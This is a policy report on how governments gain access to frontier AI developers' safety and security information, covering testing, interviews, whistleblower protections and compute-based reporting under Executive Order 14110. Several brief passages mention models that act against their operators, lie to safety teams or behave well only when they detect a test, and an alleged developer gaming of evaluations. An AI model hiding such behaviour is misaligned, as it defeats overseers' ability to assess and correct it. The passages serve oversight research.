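# Government access to AI developers' safety and security information

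## What governments need to know and how they can find out

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their models pose a national security problem because they are general tools. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can help a foreign intelligence service find the same flaws. How serious the danger is depends on the particular model, and the company that made it holds most of the relevant information. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and they never disclose much of this information.

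CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, contrasts frontier AI with earlier technologies that the US government helped to fund and develop. A government can see how a technology works when it pays for it, but otherwise it has to ask developers for that information or compel them to provide it.

Four public bodies request much of this information from developers. In the United States, developers' main point of contact is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department office that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when the department announced a turn away from "censorship and regulations". It had its current name by October 2026, after the federal government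 adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Some experts call that term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The office's earlier agreements and tests carry the name CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a British government research body that tests models, often before their release. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for electronic intelligence and codebreaking, and it also helps to defend the government's most sensitive networks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and is the only regulator of the four.

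### Four questions about a model

To assess an AI model's implications for national security, governments need to know what hostile actors could do with it, whether someone could steal it, whether it may act against the people who run it, and how soon the next model will change the assessment.

To assess the risk of hostile use, for example, an assessor needs to measure both what a model can do without its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests) and how well those safeguards withstand attack. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either measurement is misleading on its own. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, it may be safe to offer through a monitored service, but its developer should not let anyone download it. A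 model with harmless abilities may be safe to release today even if its refusals are weak, but that weakness could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Bowen and colleagues rarely found both measurements in the leading companies' published safety reports.

The companies have these test results but do not always have the knowledge to interpret them. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon takes knowledge that is largely secret. CSET reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's warheads, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

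Assessing the risk of theft requires different information. The main target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model and train its safeguards away. An assessor would want to know how many employees can reach the weights, where the copies are, what past intrusions the company has found and how well its defences held up against hired attackers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company's summary of a report it wrote with the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and sets out five security levels. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer could reach level 3, good against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4 in two to three. Level 5, which is meant to hold against a state with a billion-dollar budget, would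 take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies. (Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, as it discloses.) The ideas behind a training method are also worth stealing. They exist in code, in documents and in people's heads, and RAND points out that they can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor can see.

Agencies that use AI on classified work have to consider whether a model may act against its operators. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a policy memorandum, compares such a model to a member of staff with a security clearance, who could sabotage work or blackmail a colleague. Agencies need to know how the model behaved in tests that gave it the opportunity to misbehave, and what it has done in daily use at the company that developed it. This use, known as internal deployment, often begins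 before the public knows that the model exists. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer whose model speeds up the company's own AI research tenfold, while the safety team can no longer tell whether the model would lie to them. The model is not yet on sale, so an agency that monitors only products would miss the danger, as it would any other that arises during internal deployment. The developer may also be unable to tell the agency whether the model would act against its operators, because its own researchers may not know.

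To learn about a developer's next model, a government needs to see training plans, orders for computing power and early results from unfinished systems. Probably only a small circle of researchers and executives see these in full. Without them, a government can assess only the previous model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

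Safety information is what a developer knows about its models' dangerous capabilities, their behaviour and the safeguards on them. Security information is what it knows about the protection of its weights, code and facilities against theft and sabotage. Plans for the next model don't strictly fit either category. Companies publish a fair amount of safety information in the reports that accompany new models, but much less security information, because a full account of their security would help attackers. A government can therefore easily learn a lot about what a model does while knowing almost nothing about who could steal it.

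### Four kinds of access

An outsider can examine the model, read documents, talk to people, or inspect premises and logs.

Governments can test a model at several levels of access. Anyone can test the public version to see what an ordinary attacker would meet, but these tests don't show the model's full abilities, because safeguards get in the way and query limits keep samples small. A version with reduced safeguards shows roughly what an attacker would have after defeating the filters. The agreements that CAISI signed with three developers in May 2026 allow for such versions, according to Digital Policy Alert. Testers who have the model's weights can also watch its internal activity and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that audits need this "white-box" access, and that "black-box" access,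 which shows only questions and answers, is not enough. The time allowed for testing matters too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and the research group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testing a model cannot show whether its weights are secure or have been stolen, because the model gives the same answers either way. Testers also learn only about the model they test, and the company may have a stronger one that it has not disclosed.

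Documents can cover a developer's past and planned work, which testers cannot examine. Test results show which dangers appeared in earlier versions of a model and what the company did about them. A security audit lists weaknesses that no conversation with the model would reveal, and a training plan gives dates. Internal records can also answer questions that a published summary leaves open. Meta's public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 amounted to one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors. Bowen and colleagues could not establish from it whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. The weakness of documents is that the company writes them and chooses which to hand over. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about industries that research the harms of their own products,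 and recommends independent risk assessment as a remedy.

Interviews with developers' employees can provide information that was never written down. A researcher can explain which result worried the team and who disagreed with the decision to release, and a security engineer can describe a rule that everybody ignores. Wasil and colleagues proposed that a US agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers, a practice they say exists in nuclear security and aviation. Advisers to the US State Department have already interviewed such staff. Interviews are cheap and quick, and they often raise questions that an outsider would not have thought to ask. But employees know only part of what happens in a company, their loyalties and grudges may bias their answers, and interviews cannot measure a model's capabilities.

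Inspecting a company's premises and logs is the closest governments can come to checking what they learn from other sources. An inspector on site can see whether a room that should be locked is locked. Logs record who copied which files and what an AI agent did while unsupervised. They also allow what Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company used with the training runs it declared. A large unexplained remainder suggests an undisclosed model, which testing or interviews probably could not reliably find. Wasil and colleagues wanted resident inspectors like those in nuclear power plants. The most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe include unannounced inspections and logs that no one can alter without leaving a trace, but in January 2026 they judged such audits infeasible until late 2027 at the earliest. Logs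 also seldom show why something happened, so inspectors still need documents and interviews with staff.

### Where access comes from

Most access so far depends on developers' consent. NIST's official description of its office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the office the task of making "voluntary agreements" with developers. Companies have no legal duty to disclose information under such agreements and can stop doing so. Their policies tend to be worded to preserve that freedom. For example, xAI wrote in its safety framework that it "may" give unredacted versions of its safety publications to "appropriate government agencies" as needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI at 25 per cent for information sharing, largely because of the word "may".

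Contracts give governments a firmer way to get information. A government that buys AI can make a security audit or access to test results a condition of the sale, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this for sensitive uses such as defence. This works only with companies that want the business, and contracts can also discourage openness. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) describes commercial and contractual pressures on developers not to disclose how their models fail in classified settings.

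A statute binds reluctant companies as well as willing ones, but it is hard to word because legislators have to describe in advance what they want to see, and the useful tests change every few months. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It does not specify what that means in practice, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper.

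A court, a legislative committee or an agency with investigative powers can issue a subpoena ordering a company to produce records or a witness to testify, and a judge can punish refusal. Investigators can use subpoenas to get internal messages that no company would volunteer. But someone must already suspect something and know roughly what to ask for, and the company can only hand over records that exist, not results from tests it never ran.

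Employees who speak up are the one source inside a developer that management does not control, but the law protects them unevenly. CSET quotes an open letter in which current and former staff of frontier developers complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law. Employees may also not know whom in the government to call, as happens to some who see the danger coming in a scenario by Wasil and colleagues. Both CSET and Wasil and colleagues propose a dedicated line for such reports.

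Finally, a government can study downloadable models without anyone's permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it. This may be the only way to study the models of a foreign developer that would never sign a testing agreement. It gives a government the deepest access to the model, but no access to the developer's staff, documents or premises. It also helps only indirectly with the closed models of the leading American companies, although attacks that researchers develop on downloadable models sometimes work on closed ones too.

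### Why companies hold back

The first concern is trade secrets, because a developer's advantage over its rivals lies in its data and methods, and even narrow access can expose them. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Outside evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

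A related and reasonable fear is that this information could leak. Criminals would pay for what testers learn about getting past a model's safeguards. An agency that collected security information from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for the spies those developers are trying to keep out. Gekker and colleagues therefore want any system for sharing incident reports to have strong defences.

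Legal concerns can also discourage companies from sharing information. If harm follows, a memo that warned of the danger is evidence that the company knew about it. Competition law complicates exchanges between rivals. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that existing exemptions do not necessarily cover information about attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training material. It also argues that the companies' own sharing arrangement lacks both legal protection and government participation. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material. Public-records law is a further concern, because anyone can request documents from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency,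 and if necessary a court, decides what qualifies, perhaps years after the company handed over the document.

Some of these reasons justify silence better than others. Other industries have long handled leaks and trade secrets with confidentiality agreements, monitored laptops and reading rooms on company premises, and there is no obvious reason AI developers could not do the same. Technical methods that let testers examine a model without seeing its confidential details are less mature. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one, on small systems that were not in commercial use. Liability is harder to address, because the information a government most needs is often the most damaging in court. Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith, which would require legislation. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate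 justification, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### What governments know that companies do not

Developers also have gaps in their knowledge, since they understand their own defenses much better than they understand their attackers. Gekker and colleagues, who drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, write that private companies face hostile states with only limited access to classified intelligence about them. Only a fraction of attacks become public. An agency such as the NSA may know that a foreign service is recruiting inside AI companies, or which piece of network equipment it has learned to break into. Without this information, a company can pass its own security review in good faith and still be open to theft.

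Agencies have difficulty passing this knowledge on to developers because a specific warning can reveal how the agency got the information, and most of a developer's staff have no clearance to receive it. CSET suggests that agencies share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities, which would reveal fewer secrets. Gekker and colleagues go further and propose extending the clearance system, or something close to it, to the employees who handle the most sensitive models. Those employees would undergo background investigations into their finances, foreign contacts and travel. Gekker and colleagues concede that overly strict vetting could slow research and make the companies less attractive to the people they most want to hire.

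## Outside advisers interviewing AI company staff for the US State Department

In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, invited bids for a study of advanced AI. It wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on the technology, won the contract, worth $250,000 according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Two of the company's leaders had briefed the bureau before it invited bids.

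*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presents the findings of a thirteen-month study and a plan of action in 247 pages. It was delivered on 26 February 2024 and made public on 11 March. News reports usually mention more than 200 interviews. The report's list of interviewees extends well beyond AI company employees and includes US, British and Canadian government officials, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations, specialists in security and computing, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier developers. The executive summary gives no separate number for the developers' staff.

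Gladstone said it spoke to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to CNN's Egan in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The contract paid the advisers and gave them a reason to contact the companies, but no legal power to demand documents, test unreleased models or make anyone answer. They published employees' remarks without naming the speakers or their employers. When The Washington Times (2024) asked which companies had security problems, they declined to say, to protect their sources. It is unclear whether the department learned the names.

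The department distanced itself from the report. The first page carries a disclaimer that the views are not those of the US government, and an official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the report. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, and that people in the field disagreed about how serious and urgent the risk was. It did not answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

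### What the employees said

According to a passage quoted in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), many technical employees privately thought that their companies could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. The advisers later told The Washington Times that researchers took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work and that some people ran experiments on models without proper supervision. At one company, a security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the company's own. This was poor reasoning, since a spy service that had stolen a model would have little reason to reveal it. Nobody could have learned of the official's reasoning by testing the company's models.

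Employees also described the effects of competition. One said their employer was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another's company expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most tasks at least as well as a person) fairly soon, but the employee thought it had no adequate way to contain such a system.

A person with "direct knowledge" of one developer's practices believed that it was gaming its safety evaluations. *Defense in Depth* explains that a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass, and that teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing it. This may be the most important allegation in the document for a government that relies on testing, because the score would look the same whether or not the developer had cheated, and an insider might be the only person able to tell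 the government.

The advisers also asked experts at the developers to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, though Harris and colleagues warned that they were informal and probably biased. These estimates are high for a single year. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, without limiting it to one year, although the questions differ enough to make the comparison rough. No such incident happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest one left an 80 per cent chance of no incident.

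### How reliable the interviews are

The staff who agreed to talk may not have been representative of their companies. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Researchers with such doubts had much more reason to talk to Gladstone than their colleagues did. If 5 per cent of a developer's 1,000 researchers were alarmed, those fifty people could provide enough troubling quotations to fill a report, and a reader could not distinguish this company from one where half the staff were alarmed. The interviews are decent evidence that serious worries existed inside the companies, but weak evidence of how common they were.

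Later events suggest that worried employees were more than a tiny fringe. Fortune reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Some were senior researchers at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories also selected themselves, and their letter was more about the pace of development than about security. But it gives a minimum number of worried staff, which *Defense in Depth* could not provide.

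The employees' claims are also hard to check. An unnamed person made the claim about gamed evaluations against an unnamed company, so other developers cannot clear themselves and the company in question has no need to respond. When The Washington Times asked about the security findings, Google DeepMind replied in general terms that it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply. Some of the stories had also passed through several people. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, told the newspaper about the security official's remark on Chinese theft, which he had heard from an insider who was recounting someone's conversation with the official.

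The advisers also had their own views. Gladstone's business was briefing officials on AI, and the Harris brothers had been warning the government about its risks since 2021. Mark Beall, the third author, left to found Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that launched the day the report came out. The brothers point out that they used to run an AI start-up and share much of Silicon Valley's outlook, which makes it less likely that they were hostile to the industry from the start. I would not infer from the advisers' views or backgrounds that they misquoted anyone, but they chose which remarks to print, and outsiders have no transcripts to compare them with.

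Critics quoted in the press mostly discussed the report's drastic recommendations, and their objections do not show whether the employees were right about their companies' security. Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to outlaw training models with more than a set amount of computing power, possibly just above the level used for GPT-4, and wanted the authorities to consider banning publication of powerful models' weights. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training limit. He also asked whether a ban on open weights would simply push developers of open models to Europe. Edouard Harris said that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives to such a ban, but that a developer can never take back a model it has released. David Bader, a data scientist at the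 New Jersey Institute of Technology, found "a lot of hype" in the report but also "a lot of real-world threats", according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

### The 2025 follow-up

The Harris brothers returned to the subject in April 2025 with *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), in which they ask how the US government could support and secure a project to build AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including researchers and executives at leading developers, former intelligence officers and former special forces operators. They blacked out many passages in the report, mostly on methods of attack and defence.

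In November 2024 they also toured an AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence professionals. One member of the team estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's own security lead thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. This is stronger evidence than most of the interviews, because it combines a visit with the judgement of someone who had planned such attacks and an admission from the person responsible for preventing them.

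The most specific testimony came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security flaws. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers undetected. Hired attackers had found the second flaw, and staff had recorded it in internal documents and on Slack, but the researcher said both flaws went unaddressed for months. He did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. An agency with access to OpenAI's records could probably have checked his account quickly, but Gladstone could only publish it.

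Some broader claims go beyond the published evidence. *Defense in Depth* said that attempts to steal models were likely to succeed, "if they have not already". In June 2024 Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", and in 2025 the brothers wrote that, according to insiders, foreign states had regularly been stealing the weights of leading models. The public cases they cite include a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who took trade secrets and a stolen Microsoft encryption key. These are real cases of espionage, but none is a theft of a frontier model's weights. The brothers may have stronger evidence that they cannot publish.

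Harris and Harris also asked twelve current or former researchers at frontier developers about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. Typical estimates ran from 10 to 80 per cent. The brothers saw no difference between the estimates of researchers with a financial stake in the companies and those without one, and argue that this undermines the theory that insiders exaggerate the danger to win favourable regulation. With twelve people, though, they could have detected only a very large difference.

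Insiders' guesses can easily be mistaken for testimony once someone summarises them. In a footnote, another former OpenAI researcher disputes the suggestion that the company's leaders underestimate foreign spies. He thinks they understand the threat and don't care, but adds that this is "just my guess" and that he has no direct knowledge of their thinking. Harris and Harris printed the caveat, but an official who reads only a one-page summary might not see it.

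Insiders' expectations about progress proved more accurate. Some said in early 2025 that AI was writing up to half of their company's code and would reach 75 per cent by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, whatever the exact figure was at the end of 2025. An outside tester would have struggled in 2025 to learn what these insiders reported, because it concerned how staff worked and what they planned.

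Gladstone AI also produced a policy guide for Congress. In the press release, the company quoted Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who credited the team with informing the department's leaders about advanced AI. The interviews may therefore have influenced officials more through briefings than through the 247-page report.

The follow-up suggests that such interviews could become harder to get. One former researcher told the brothers that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

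### Making interviews routine

Wasil and colleagues suggest that the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) or CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, could conduct the regular interviews they propose. Akash Wasil and four co-authors devoted a separate paper to the method, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (2024). In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer puts the same core questions to everyone but is free to pursue an unexpected answer. Wasil and colleagues suggest asking about:

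- the most impressive things the company's AI can do
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research
- which capabilities are most worrying for national security
- the company's safety plans and safety culture

Repeating the interviews would correct one weakness of Gladstone's work, which was a snapshot. If researchers at three companies say in spring that AI has doubled the speed of their work and in autumn that it has quadrupled it, the agency has a warning even if each estimate is rough, and the estimates may be very rough. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. An agency would do well to ask for logs or measurements as well.

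Regular interviews could also reduce the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, as long as the agency chooses the interviewees. If managers choose, the agency will probably meet the company's most reassuring employees. The agency would do better to draw names from a staff list, include junior engineers and people who have recently left, and keep managers and company lawyers out of the interviews.

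Other industries' protections for people who speak candidly could serve as models. In American aviation, pilots and mechanics can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids employment agreements that would discourage a nuclear worker from giving it information. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline whose staff are trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, an employee warns a senior official, who dismisses the warning because he lacks the background to understand it.

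Anonymity is harder to provide at an AI developer than at an airline. Thousands of pilots might report the same confusing runway, but perhaps ten people have seen a particular training plan. If one of them tells an agency about the plan and the agency asks the company about it, managers will have a short list of suspects. The agency can wait or ask a broader question that also covers the plan, but either would slow its response.

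Without a law requiring them, the interviews would also depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company could coach its staff beforehand. Even honest researchers cannot report problems they have not noticed, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Governments have so far used such interviews mainly for research. UK AISI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how soon AI might automate their work and how to test for this, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists an international interview programme as one way governments could monitor AI projects. This would be difficult in countries where researchers can be imprisoned for talking to a foreign official.

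### What protects employees who talk

Most of what an employee could usefully tell a government is confidential under their contract. Federal law makes some exceptions. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. Neither exception clearly covers a researcher who thinks a legal training run is dangerous.

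In May 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said that it would not enforce these terms. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures.

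California went further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026 and also requires companies to publish safety information. Its whistleblower clause protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting or use contracts to stop them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response.

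The clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to find an unlocked server during other work would have to rely on weaker general laws. Poor security qualifies only if the employee can connect it to a catastrophe or to a breach of the law, for example because the company is ignoring its published security practices. A private adviser is probably not a "federal authority", so even a safety researcher who spoke to a firm like Gladstone might not be protected under SB 53, although the same conversation with a State Department official could qualify.

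The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, even if the lapse is legal, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. Contractors would have the same protection as employees, and no employment agreement could waive it. The bill will expire if Congress does not enact it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

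Even this bill might not reassure many of the people a government would most like to interview. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad. Some presumably work on visas tied to their jobs, and a worker on the common H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The bill would let a dismissed employee take the case to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days.

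## Compulsory reporting under the US Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

Gladstone's advisers relied on people who were willing to talk. On 30 October 2023, while they were still working on their report, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require information from the companies themselves. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), section 4.2 of the order was the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. The section, which lasted less than fifteen months, drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence.

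### What developers had to report

The order applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Its text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards blocked these tasks, which was sensible because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

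These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done about them

Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

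Under the order, officials were to receive much more than developers publish in their safety reports, including security information and some advance notice of the next model. The duty to report tests was weaker. Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or to report when a particular capability appeared.

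### The compute threshold

Companies can't be sure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so they could not rely on the definition alone to decide when to report. The order set numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters whose machines sat in one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

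Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations

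The exact product is 1.02 × 10^26, so the developer would have to report. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would not have to report, though the two models would be almost indistinguishable. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could complete the larger run in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed.

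A training compute threshold is useful because developers know in advance how much computing power they will use, so a government can learn about a model before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and judges that the order used its threshold this way.

But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better data, optimisation techniques and new designs can make a model more capable without more compute, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many large models, for example, use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model above used 100 billion per token, its training would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which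 gives it many of the larger model's abilities with little compute.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^26 operations at two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Many of those would be well behind the frontier by then. The paper also forecast that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models. The order directed the department to update the thresholds regularly, which allowed for such a change.

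While the order was in force, almost every model on the market was below the reporting threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* found no model officially reported to have reached 10^26 operations by July 2024, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) identified none as of February 2025. The order therefore mainly affected models that companies were planning or training, rather than those already in public use.

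### Whether the Act stretched that far

The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses the power to survey manufacturers, and in one survey it asked about the use of older types of Chinese-made chips in critical American supply chains.

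AI reporting had no end date, whereas earlier surveys were mostly one-off exercises that ended in a long assessment (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). The Bureau had done one such survey on artificial intelligence in 1994. Prominent Republicans called this new use of the Act unlawful, and the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that the Act was an emergency statute, unsuited to peacetime purposes with no direct link to defence production.

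Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes a detailed case against the order. Mehra argues that Section 705 exists to help administer the rest of the Act, which is about ensuring that the country has the goods it needs for its defence, and that AI was not in short supply. Mehra thinks the reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation. Mehra also thinks a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find extraordinary powers in a statute unless Congress clearly granted them.

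The point about purpose has some force. In later explaining why it needed companies' safety tests, the Bureau relied heavily on the argument that the armed forces would want to build the models into military equipment and had to know whether they were reliable. That seems an indirect reason to ask whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon. The Bureau also gave a more direct reason: the defence industry had to prepare for enemies using such models.

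Mehra is less convincing on the order's aims. She objects that the reporting duties rested on vague concerns about ethics and bias, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose. Section 4.2 is about weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the theft of model weights. She also accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to what Section 4.2 did.

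Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, thought the reporting duty was probably lawful. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He quoted the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would be controversial but considered the authority "strong". No developer sued, so the courts never ruled on the question.

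### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford that day that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the information.

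The survey is the only reporting under section 4.2 that the Bureau has publicly confirmed. The Bureau called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The Bureau said it had collected information on the subjects listed in the order, but it did not publish the companies' names or answers. Section 705 forbids disclosure of confidential answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials learned anything new from the survey.

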